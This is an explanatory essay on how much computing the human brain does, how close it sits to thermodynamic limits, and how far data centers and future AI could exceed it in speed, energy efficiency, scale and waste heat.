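To judge how close the brain is to the physical limits, we need to know how much energy it uses and how much computing it does with that energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody has measured how much computing it does, and serious estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 or more. People who agree about the physics can therefore still disagree about how efficient the brain is.

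### How much computing a brain does

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any mental task a human brain can perform, given the right software. This is a different question from how many FLOP the brain performs. A shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge to study is made of steel. The steel bridge contains no bricks, but we can still work out how many bricks would do the same job, though a better design might need fewer.

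Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts the brain's signals. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals per second. In a simple model, each signal takes one FLOP to process. Carlsmith allows up to 100 to cover more complicated synapses and learning, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. Working out when each neuron should fire takes a similar amount of computation.

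A second method starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do. EfficientNet-B2, a program that recognizes objects in pictures, uses about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per picture. People can recognize about ten pictures per second, so matching that pace takes 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per second. Carlsmith guesses that this task occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity, and that fully human performance would take 100 times as much computing as the program uses. This gives 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up", and other guesses give a wider range.

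The remaining methods use the brain's energy supply and the rate at which it passes signals between its parts.

| Starting point | FLOP per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Synaptic events and firing neurons | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Picture recognition in the visual cortex | 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| The retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> |
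| The retina, from neural networks that predict its output | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Energy supply and the Landauer limit | at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10<sup>21</sup>.

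Counting small parts can greatly overstate what a machine does. Allowing one FLOP per clock cycle for each of the 20 billion transistors in NVIDIA's V100 chip gives 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10<sup>14</sup> the chip actually performs. Neurons may also be redundant. In recordings from living brains, the activity of thousands of neighboring neurons often follows only about ten independent patterns. But single neurons might do more than the simple models assume. One neural network that imitates a neuron in detail needs about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per second, so 10<sup>11</sup> such neurons would need 10<sup>21</sup>.

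### The ceiling set by the Landauer limit

At 310 kelvin, the temperature of the body, erasing a bit releases at least 2.97 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. With 20 watts, a brain can therefore erase at most

20/(2.97 × 10<sup>-21</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second.

Every ordinary FLOP erases bits, so this is also the most FLOP per second that an ideal conventional computer could perform on 20 watts. Carlsmith lowers the figure to about 10<sup>21</sup> for 8-bit numbers, and to 10<sup>19</sup> for multiplier circuits designed like today's.

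The ceiling does not strictly apply to the brain's abilities, because the number of erasures does not determine the amount of computing. Factoring a product of two primes can take an enormous number of steps, but in principle it requires no erasures, since the original number can be recovered from its factors. Many of the experts Carlsmith consulted still thought it likely that matching the brain takes far fewer FLOP than the number of bits the brain could erase.

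The physicist David Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computing, gave reasons for this in an interview with Carlsmith. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert accepted the ceiling as a rough first calculation. The calculation suits a simplified brain that takes in some information, finishes one computation and then starts the next. A real brain takes in information continuously and computes many things at once, and Wolpert thought a rigorous version would take a large research project.

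Wolpert also expected the ceiling to substantially overestimate how much the brain computes, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery just to move one bit along its axon. Measurements of axons support this, since even the theoretical minimum energy for sending an impulse along one centimeter of thin axon is more than 500 million times the Landauer limit.

Ribosomes, the structures in a cell that assemble proteins, come much closer to the Landauer limit. Wolpert had helped to show that they use only about 100 times the energy that the limit requires for their computation. He expected neurons to be much less efficient but did not know by how much.

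In the same interview, Wolpert argued that a reusable computer cannot get around the Landauer limit with reversible operations, because it must eventually erase its records and its old input. This is true of the input, but Bennett's method clears the intermediate records without erasing them.

The ceiling is about seven million times Carlsmith's best guess of 10<sup>15</sup>, so it is useful mainly against claims that the brain does an extreme amount of computing.

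### The energy for one synaptic event

A more useful figure is the energy the brain uses per synaptic event. At 10<sup>14</sup> events per second, the middle of Carlsmith's range, 20 watts comes to 2 × 10<sup>-13</sup> joules per event, about 70 million times the Landauer limit. The factor falls to seven million at 10<sup>15</sup> events per second and rises to 700 million at 10<sup>13</sup>.

This factor does not measure waste, because a synaptic event involves much more than erasing one bit. Carlsmith cites loose estimates that 40% of the brain's energy, or 8 watts, goes to tasks other than signaling. Excluding this upkeep lowers the factor from 70 million to 40 million.

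People disagree about how much of the rest is necessary. Signals have to be strong enough to survive thermal noise, and they have to travel through a great length of wiring. A synapse also does something like a multiplication when it scales each incoming signal by its own strength, which requires some precision.

### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

The programmer Jacob Cannell tried to calculate the least energy that these functions require. In *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, he assumed that the brain runs on 10 watts and concluded that it is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be on that power. A conventional machine in this sense turns the energy of its signals into heat, as neurons and ordinary chips do.

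Cannell was interested in what the brain's distance from the physical limits implies for an intelligence explosion. If the brain were six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, hardware could improve about a millionfold after matching it, and self-improving AI might achieve this quickly. Hardware that matches the brain has little room left to improve if the brain is already close to the limits.

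Cannell starts with the energy that separates a 0 from a 1, measured in electronvolts. One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10<sup>-19</sup> joules, or about 54 times the Landauer limit at body temperature. He calculates that thermal noise would make a switch fail 49% of the time at 0.02 electronvolts, which is close to the Landauer limit, and 1% of the time at 0.1 electronvolts. High reliability takes about 1 electronvolt.

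The next step is multiplication. A synapse represents a quantity by the number of ions that flow through it, and this number varies at random. The variation grows only as the square root of the number, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many ions. Eight bits take roughly 4<sup>8</sup>, or 65,000, ions. At 0.1 electronvolts per ion, one multiplication needs about 6,000 electronvolts. Cannell notes that the predicted number of ions is similar to estimates of how many cross the membrane when a synapse receives a signal.

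Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometer long, roughly the size of an electron's quantum wave. Passing a bit from one tile to the next uses at least one bit's worth of energy. Sending a bit reliably therefore takes 100 femtojoules per millimeter, or about 10 at low voltage with elaborate error correction. If all the brain's wiring carries an average of 10 bits per second, it needs about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts at lower reliability or lower bit rates.

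The table compares these estimates with the brain's actual energy use, assuming 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic events per second.

| | Joules per event | Multiple of the Landauer limit | Power for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> | 1 | 0.3 millionths of a watt |
| One reliable switch, by Cannell's figure | 1.6 × 10<sup>-19</sup> | 54 | 16 millionths of a watt |
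| One 8-bit analog multiplication, by Cannell's figure | 10<sup>-15</sup> | 320,000 | 0.1 watts |
| Wiring, by Cannell's figures | 10<sup>-15</sup> to 10<sup>-14</sup> | 340,000 to 3.4 million | 0.1 to 1 watt |
| Upkeep | 8 × 10<sup>-14</sup> | 27 million | 8 watts |
| Everything the brain does | 2 × 10<sup>-13</sup> | 67 million | 20 watts |

By these figures, multiplication and wiring together need between 0.2 and 1.1 watts. Upkeep takes another 8 watts, which leaves about 11 of the 20 watts unexplained. So even if all of Cannell's minimums are right, the brain's signaling uses 10 to 60 times the minimum power. Cannell concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit, but that requires more favorable numbers. With 10<sup>15</sup> events per second and a total of 10 watts, the brain would use five to nine times the minimum.

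Cannell also compares the brain with graphics chips. He estimates that a 2021 chip performed about as many operations per second as a brain, used 30 times as much power, and was within one or two orders of magnitude of its practical limit. If so, the brain would have to be near the limit too. But this comparison assumes a value for the brain's operations per second, which nobody has measured.

### What the laws of physics require

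A forum user called DaemonicSigil disputed all three of Cannell's minimums in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023).

DaemonicSigil's first objection is that the energy used to hold a bit need not become heat. Cannell had cited a paper by Michael Frank, who works on reversible chips. In one section, Frank assumes that a computer loses all of a bit's energy when it erases the bit, but he later explains that the computer could recover part of it. The erasure experiments support DaemonicSigil, because they released little more heat than the Landauer limit even though the energy barriers holding the bits were much higher than that limit.

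Physics also doesn't require a machine to multiply with ions or other analog quantities. A digital machine that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them has to erase at most 16 bits. DaemonicSigil therefore puts the minimum energy below 0.32 electronvolts, almost 20,000 times less than Cannell's 6,000. Even if the brain somehow needs the noise of analog signals, adding noise doesn't raise the minimum, because a machine can take random bits from the heat around it and even gain a little energy by doing so.

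Moving a bit also requires no minimum energy. A hard disk drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy, and slowing it down at the other end could in principle recover the energy used to launch it.

The dispute over wires continued in a contest. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), a forum user offered a prize for serious checks of Cannell's technical claims, and others added money. More than 100 comments followed. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), the four winners, DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil, Steven Byrnes and spxtr, received $150 each.

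Byrnes rejected the tile model of a wire, which treats each nanometer as a separate bit that its neighbor has to overwrite. When the voltage at one end of a 0.1-millimeter wire rises smoothly over 0.1 nanoseconds, the signal crosses the wire in less than a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises almost equally along the whole length. The parts of the wire never hold different values, so there is nothing to erase between them.

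Another entry calculated the loss in a real coaxial cable 100 meters long. With 1 watt of signal power at 5 gigahertz, about 0.9 watts turn into heat. By the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the cable could still carry up to 160 billion bits per second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. Such a cable is far too thick for a chip or a brain, but a fundamental minimum for wires would have to apply to it too.

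Cannell's estimate matches ordinary chips. Charging a wire on a chip takes about 100 femtojoules per millimeter at 0.7 volts, but would take only about 2 femtojoules per millimeter at 0.1 volts, a fifth of the minimum the tile model allows. The agreement at normal voltages is therefore poor evidence that the tile model describes a law of nature.

The contest's organizer had been very sympathetic to Cannell's view and had given a talk on it, but became much more skeptical and judged the tile model "likely invalid". The change of mind is weak evidence, since the organizer claimed no expertise and awarded the prizes for moving the debate forward, not for being right. Even without it, Byrnes's arguments and the cable calculation are convincing evidence that Cannell's minimums are not thermodynamic limits.

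### What engineers could build

Cannell replied to DaemonicSigil that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers. He agreed that reversible machines could eventually be more efficient, but doubted that they would be practical at room temperature and pointed out that very few people work on them.

Cannell and DaemonicSigil also disagree about whether better wires are practical. An optical link can carry a bit a long way with little loss, but Cannell cites one of the best available devices as using 5,000 femtojoules to convert each bit between electricity and light. A copper wire uses 100 femtojoules per millimeter to carry a bit, so light saves energy only over distances of more than 5 centimeters. Light's wavelength is also about a thousand times an electron's, which makes optical parts too bulky for most connections within a chip. Cannell considers superconducting wires even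 less practical. DaemonicSigil replied that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, so a refrigerated computer could use them, and that future engineers might find another kind of low-loss wire.

Cannell has a better argument, which is that the brain saves energy by keeping its memory where it computes. A synapse both stores its strength and applies it, while a graphics chip keeps such numbers in separate memory a few centimeters away. A network the size of the brain has about 10<sup>15</sup> bits of these numbers, and moving them all 3 centimeters takes 3,000 joules at Cannell's figure for wires. At 100 updates per second, that is 300,000 watts just for moving data. The brain sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of those than synapses. This advantage does not depend on the tile model, because real chips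 use about that much energy to move data. Engineers could copy the arrangement, and some already build experimental chips that compute inside their memory.

It is unclear how much precision a synapse needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked in the contest's comments why a brain near the limit would use about 10,000 transmitter molecules and thousands of ions to transmit one signal. Cannell answered that the synapse needs them for precision, because it works like a connection in an artificial neural network, which has to store its strength, multiply by it and adjust it during learning. He estimated that it needs about 8 bits of precision. Yudkowsky did not think this explained the large numbers.

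The choice of 8 bits matters a great deal. Cannell also cites measurements from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, that give synapses an average precision of about 5 bits. By his rule, a 5-bit multiplication needs 64 times less energy than an 8-bit one, or about 100 electronvolts. Cannell replies that the most precise synapses account for most of the total energy, since the minimum energy rises steeply with precision. Measuring how precision varies across the brain, and how much of that precision the brain uses, could settle the question.

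A separate calculation for conventional chips gives a result close to Cannell's 6,000 electronvolts. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for silicon chips was 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit FLOP per joule. An 8-bit multiplier needs about four times as much circuitry, so each 8-bit FLOP would use about 5,300 electronvolts. The near agreement may be partly luck, because Ho and colleagues counted transistors and short wires, while Cannell counted ions. But it suggests that 6,000 electronvolts is a reasonable estimate of what a conventional chip could achieve, even though physics allows much less.

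At this limit, a silicon chip could perform about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> 8-bit FLOP per second on the brain's 20 watts. The table compares that with Carlsmith's range for the computing power needed to match a brain.

| FLOP per second needed to match the brain | The brain compared with silicon at its limit |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> (low end) | about 2,000 times less efficient |
| 10<sup>15</sup> (best guess) | about 20 times less efficient |
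| 10<sup>17</sup> (high end) | about 4 times more efficient |

Cannell's conclusion about conventional machines could therefore be right, but it depends on how much computing the brain does. The comparison also favors silicon, because Ho and colleagues left out the energy used by main memory, while the brain's 20 watts include its memory and its upkeep.

### What "near the limit" means

Cannell returned to the subject in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023), an attack on Yudkowsky's prediction that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. Yudkowsky had written in 2021 that the brain's computation was about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit at its temperature. He argued that this was because neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of axon before they can fire again.

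If the limit is the Landauer limit, Yudkowsky's figure is reasonable, though it may overstate the brain's efficiency. It is close to the factor of 300,000 that Laughlin and colleagues calculated for sending one bit through a single synapse in a blowfly's eye, but more than 100 times smaller than the 70 million that comes from dividing the brain's whole energy supply among its synaptic events.

Cannell thought Yudkowsky must have meant the limit for conventional machines. Yudkowsky had contrasted neurons with ATP synthase, an enzyme that wastes almost no energy, and had blamed the brain's inefficiency on its ion pumps. Cannell argued that neither point has anything to do with reversible computers. On this reading, six orders of magnitude is much too large.

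Much of the disagreement came from using one phrase for two different limits. One commenter complained that Cannell often wrote that the brain was near the thermodynamic limits for computation when he meant the limits of computers that people know how to build. Cannell agreed that the criticism was fair and that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation".

The difference matters because a new kind of device could get around a limit on conventional machines, but not a law of thermodynamics. Cannell considered the weaker claim enough to argue against a scenario in which an AI system on ordinary chips quickly rewrites itself to become vastly more capable. He did not expect reversible computers to arrive in time to help it.

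### Birds and aircraft

Even a perfectly efficient brain could be much less capable than a machine that uses more energy. In a comment on *Brain Efficiency*, the forum user Vaniver compared brains and computers to birds and aircraft. Birds fly a long way on few calories, and aircraft became useful without matching that efficiency. A jet burns far more fuel, but it can take passengers from New York to London in a few hours, and fuel is cheap.

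The brain runs on 20 watts because human ancestors had difficulty finding food and staying cool. Computers don't have that restriction. Byrnes pointed out that if an AI system as capable as a person used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would still cost less than the minimum wage where he lived. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running such a system at 20 kilowatts would cost two dollars an hour.

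AI developers already accept this tradeoff. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime using orders of magnitude less energy than modern AI systems. A human brain uses about 19 billion joules in its first 30 years. The New Carlisle data center could use that much in 18 seconds.

Cannell accepts that the brain is slow, with steps and signals that are both about a million times slower than a chip's. He explains this as a good use of a small energy budget. In his calculation, a brain-like machine that used 10 watts at the brain's speed would use 10 kilowatts if it ran a thousand times as fast, and 10 megawatts if it ran a million times as fast. An animal could not supply even 10 kilowatts, but a company could supply 10 megawatts. Cooling the machine would be harder than powering it.

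Energy per operation also doesn't measure how well a mind chooses its operations. Cannell argues that the brain's methods are efficient too, at least in vision, because people recognize objects in a tenth of a second to a second, enough time for only about a dozen to a hundred sequential steps. But a commenter replied that a better method might use far fewer operations but need a thousand sequential steps. Neurons are too slow for evolution to have used such a method, though a chip could run it easily. Carlsmith similarly warns that the minimum computing needed to match a brain could be lower than all his estimates.

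Cannell replied to Vaniver that electricity is cheap but not free. He estimated that, given the right software, a thousand graphics chips could run a thousand copies of a brain-sized network, with each copy using about 1 kilowatt, or $2,000 a year in power and cooling. He agreed that this cost would not hold back the first human-level systems, and that the supply of chips was a tighter constraint. Energy does more to limit how many such systems can run. The world produces less than 5 trillion watts by his figure, enough for at most 250 million minds at 20 kilowatts each, or 250 billion at the 20 watts of a human brain.

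## Estimates of how far engineered minds could exceed the brain

Estimates of how far engineered minds could exceed the human brain combine measured quantities, such as the Sun's output, with guesses about software that nobody has written yet. The guesses usually affect the result more than the measurements do.

An engineered mind could exceed a brain in four ways, and improving one does not necessarily improve the others. The table's energy figures use Carlsmith's best guess that matching a brain takes 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second.

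| Way of exceeding a brain | What limits it | Rough room |
|---|---|---|
| Faster thought | signal delay and cooling | about 10 million times, at the brain's energy per operation |
| Less energy per unit of thought | heat from erasing bits, for conventional machines | about 6 times in silicon with 16-bit numbers (20 with 8-bit), up to 7 million times at the Landauer limit |
| More minds, or larger ones | energy, materials and money | the Sun's whole output equals the power of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> brains |
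| Better algorithms | no known physical law | a guess |

A developer with more computing power has to choose how to divide it among running more copies of an AI system, making each copy think faster and making each copy more capable. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* quotes an estimate from Greenblatt that a millionfold rise in effective compute might bring 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. If these factors simply multiply, copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000, which leaves a factor of 250 for making each copy more capable, though nobody has measured such a conversion.

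### A data center counted in brains

The Colossus 2 data center can supply 946 megawatts to its computing hardware, as much power as about 47 million brains use. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 1.1 million H100 equivalents, each of which is the peak performance of one H100 chip. Ho and colleagues give that as 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second, so the site can perform at most

(1.1 × 10<sup>6</sup>) × (9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second.

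At the estimated limit for silicon, 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> 16-bit FLOP per joule, the same power would support 2.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP per second. Dividing each total by the FLOP per second needed to match one brain gives the number of brain-equivalents.

| FLOP per second to match one brain | With present chips | At the limit for silicon |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> (low) | 110 million | 27 billion |
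| 10<sup>15</sup> (best guess) | 1.1 million | 270 million |
| 10<sup>17</sup> (high) | 11,000 | 2.7 million |

The speed of an H100 and the power consumption of a brain are well known. Epoch AI estimates the site's power and chips from evidence such as satellite images and permits, and the silicon limit comes from a model. The computing needed to match a brain is by far the least certain input, varying by a factor of 10,000 between the rows, while the two columns differ by a factor of only 250. We therefore know less about how many brains the data center could match today than about how much silicon chips could still improve.

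The low estimate is the only one under which the site, using present chips, runs more minds than the number of brains its power could sustain. The 946 megawatts exclude cooling, so including it makes the comparison slightly worse for the machine. Epoch AI adds 20% to 40% by default for a site's cooling and other overheads.

The table also assumes that software exists that uses each FLOP as efficiently as the estimate requires. Memory is another problem. If a brain's synapses hold 10<sup>15</sup> bits, and the site has 80 gigabytes of fast memory per H100 equivalent, as on an actual H100, that memory could hold the synapses of only about 700 different brains. A million copies of one mind could share most of their stored numbers, as the users of a language model do now, so a data center is much better suited to running many copies of one mind than many different minds.

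### The Forethought estimate

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, added up the room left for effective compute to grow. They published it through the research organization Forethought as a rough research note, and they set aside regulation and other human constraints. The software part goes as follows:

1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This is what 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second comes to over 30 years.
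2. Training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP if the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 was as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
3. If GPT-6's computations were as useful as a person's, its training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.
4. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's could add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude.
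5. The total is 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

For the fourth step, Davidson and colleagues argue that people spend little of their lives in focused study, that evolution searches blindly, and that brains have to meet biological constraints. People also differ a great deal in ability, which suggests the typical brain is not the best possible. These are good reasons to expect some room for improvement, but they don't determine how much.

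For chips, the Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> bit erasures per joule. Multiplying or adding two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits of input into 8 bits of output, so at least 8 bits disappear. Davidson and colleagues allow a little more for intermediate steps and assume ten erasures per FLOP:

(3 × 10<sup>20</sup>)/10 = 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule

By one estimate, present chips perform 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule and could become three million times more energy-efficient. That is an improvement of 6.5 orders of magnitude, which the estimate rounds down to 6. If chips never get past the limit for silicon, they could improve only by a factor of about 200, or 2 orders of magnitude. Reversible computing could allow an improvement of more than 6 orders of magnitude.

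In one estimate of how far chip production could grow, AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases multiply to a factor of 300,000, or roughly 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the energy the Sun emits would add about 9 more orders of magnitude.

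| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Measured or well established | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | – | all the inputs, especially the gains beyond the brain |
| Chip technology | 6 | Landauer limit, efficiency of present chips | ten erasures per FLOP, and that chips can get close to the limit |
| Production on Earth | 5 | sunlight, present energy use | how much sunlight people would collect, and AI's share of it |
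| Production in space | 9 | the Sun's output | that anyone could capture it |

Software alone gives 13 orders of magnitude. Software and chip technology together give 19, and adding production raises the total to 24 on Earth or 33 with the whole Sun.

The energy figures can be checked against *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), which puts human energy use at 633 exajoules (10<sup>18</sup> joules) a year and the sunlight that reaches the Earth at 5.5 million exajoules a year. Increasing energy use 3,000-fold would take about a third of that sunlight, which is physically possible but would leave little room for anything else. The Sun's total output is more than six billion times this increased use, so the figure of 9 for space is on the low side.

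Davidson and colleagues' assumption about GPT-6 is harder to defend, because Colossus 2, at its peak 16-bit speed, would need almost three years to perform 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. If a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP can produce a model as capable as the GPT-6 they had in mind, present methods are only three orders of magnitude behind human learning, and the software total falls by two orders of magnitude.

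Other changes to the assumptions affect the total for Earth as follows.

| Changed assumption | Total instead of 24 |
|---|---|
| Gains beyond the brain are 4 or 12 orders of magnitude, not 8 | 20 or 28 |
| Chips stop at the limit for silicon | 20 |
| Matching a brain takes 10<sup>13</sup> or 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, not 10<sup>15</sup> | 26 or 22 |
| A FLOP erases 700 bits, as Carlsmith's figure for today's multiplier circuits implies | 22 |

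Counting the whole Sun changes the total most, but whether to count it depends on how far into the future one chooses to look. Among the assumptions about Earth, the guess about how much better software could be than the brain's has the largest effect, with a range of eight orders of magnitude.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a similarly wide range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude for the software gains that remain once AI has automated AI research. The estimate came from asking people how software might improve beyond the brain's level and how large they guessed the gains would be, then having others review the answers. The paper describes "a fair amount of guesswork", and in a comment on the LessWrong version, the author called one part of the estimate "especially ungrounded".

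If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it has grown by nearly two of the 24 orders of magnitude since Forethought published its note in February 2025. The rest would take about 22 years at that pace. We cannot tell from the total how much more capable a mind with 10<sup>24</sup> times the effective compute would be.

### How much heat the Earth can lose

A computer on Earth turns its electricity into heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The radiation rises as the fourth power of temperature, so the Earth has to get about 0.25% warmer to radiate 1% more. At an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin, that is 0.72 degrees.

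The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or 3.8 million exajoules a year by Nachtrieb and Smith's figures. Human energy use adds 0.017% to this, which warms the planet by about 0.012 degrees. Warming it by one degree would take an extra 1.4%, or 84 times as much energy as people use now. That is about 1,700 trillion watts, enough to power 85 trillion brains. The amount needed for one degree of warming is actually lower, because melting ice and other feedbacks would add to the warming.

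According to UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, human energy use released an average of 0.028 watts of heat per square meter worldwide in 2005, about 1% of the heating from greenhouse gases. Energy use of 633 exajoules a year would release 0.039 watts per square meter. The heat matters more locally, and averaged 0.68 watts per square meter over western Europe.

The calculation applies to fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) points out that solar and wind power instead redirect heat already flowing through the Earth's climate. If the 3,000-fold increase in energy in the Forethought estimate came from fusion, the same formula would give about 30 degrees of warming.

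Zhu and Zhu argue that heat will be the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades. Their first paper gives no figure for how much the Earth can take, but the second does. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, start from the 1.36 watts per square meter by which the heat the Earth absorbs exceeds the heat it radiates. This adds up to 2.19 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules a year. They calculate that 1.42 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules would warm the planet by the 0.3 degrees they say remain before 1.5 degrees of global warming, and divide:

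(1.42 × 10<sup>23</sup>)/(2.19 × 10<sup>22</sup>) ≈ 6.5 years

The division is correct, but AI contributes almost nothing to the 6.5-year countdown. Greenhouse gases cause most of Earth's energy imbalance by trapping heat from the Sun. AI data centers had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which is 0.00006 watts per square meter of Earth's surface, or one part in 23,000 of the imbalance. Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat "currently a minor factor" and describe the 6.5 years as the path without AI.

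They also suggest that uncontrolled growth of AI could shorten the countdown to four or five years. To shorten it to five years, AI would have to release an average of about 200 trillion watts over the whole period, ten times humanity's current energy use.

Zhu and Zhu's starting point is also out of date. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Earth System Science Data, 2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37 degrees in 2025, 0.13 degrees short of 1.5, and projects that it will pass 1.5 in about four years. Zhu and Zhu's method would give less than three years. The 1.5-degree limit is a target that governments agreed on. Zhu and Zhu treat it as the point where ecosystems collapse irreversibly, but their heat calculation gives no reason to expect a collapse there.

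Waste heat would become a serious limit if energy use kept growing exponentially. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) finds that growth of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years if all human energy use grew by 15% a year, but they take that rate from AI's electricity use. If only AI grew at that rate, starting from 30 gigawatts, it would take about 73 years to warm the Earth by one degree and 105 years to bring its surface to the boiling point.

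AI could use 56,000 times as much power as it had at the end of 2025 before its heat warmed the Earth by one degree. That is nearly five orders of magnitude, close to the growth that Davidson and colleagues allow for on Earth. Limits on money, materials and construction will probably slow AI's growth long before its heat matters to the global climate.

### Advantages of digital minds and ceilings below physics

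The power of one brain-equivalent does not reflect the abilities that digital minds have and brains lack. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that grow with computing power. A digital mind can take in and produce information faster, process it faster, and hold far more in working memory. It can move to another computer, and people can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. Copies can also share their experience directly, including the raw parameter updates from learning.

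Digital minds also have disadvantages. Analog computing could in principle use less energy than digital computing, and a digital machine has to convert signals whenever it deals with the physical world. Genewein and colleagues also report an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine with a much faster connection to the world might never need to form them.

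Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent if it outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and does so at least ten times as fast. Ten thousand experts would do 100,000 years of work in that time. Using the best guess for the brain's computing power, Colossus 2 could supply 100,000 brain-years of computation in about a month, if the right software existed and the work could be divided that finely.

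Genewein and colleagues also list limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Computing has physical limits, experiments and construction take time, and observations are incomplete and imprecise. Some problems would take too many steps to solve, and others, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop, provably have no general solution. These limits are too general to settle whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure aging or simulate a whole human brain.

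Ord's list of ceilings for an intelligence explosion includes the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, training data and the solar system's resources. Training data, for instance, leave out much of what people know but never put into words. The list also includes flaws in the AI system that starts the process and the limits of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, and could lose a game in which the other side started with a large enough advantage.

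Ord's list suggests that two intelligence explosions could end at very different levels. Writers on the subject often assume instead that only the limits of intelligence itself would stop an explosion, so they treat the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. The Forethought total of 24 accounts for limited resources, but not for a shortage of data or a flawed starting system, and it assumes that chips get past the limit for silicon.

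### Whether more computing keeps paying off

Extra computing power helps very little with some problems. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. Suppose they double every two days. Halving the spacing of a forecast's grid in all three dimensions, and its time step as well, takes 16 times as much computing, so a millionfold increase allows five halvings. If each halving also halves the starting error, the forecast reaches only ten days further ahead, and this also requires much better measurements.

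Problems whose difficulty grows exponentially behave similarly. If solving a puzzle with n parts takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, a computer a million times as powerful can solve a puzzle with only about 20 more parts in the same time. All 24 orders of magnitude in the Forethought estimate would add only about 80 parts. Mathematicians have proved that some problems need exponentially many steps, including playing perfectly in a version of chess that allows boards of any size.

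The theory of ideal intelligence gives another reason to expect shrinking returns. Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans accordingly. No other agent can score higher on average across all computable tasks when simpler tasks count more. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations need very rapid growth in computing power to achieve linear gains in intelligence.

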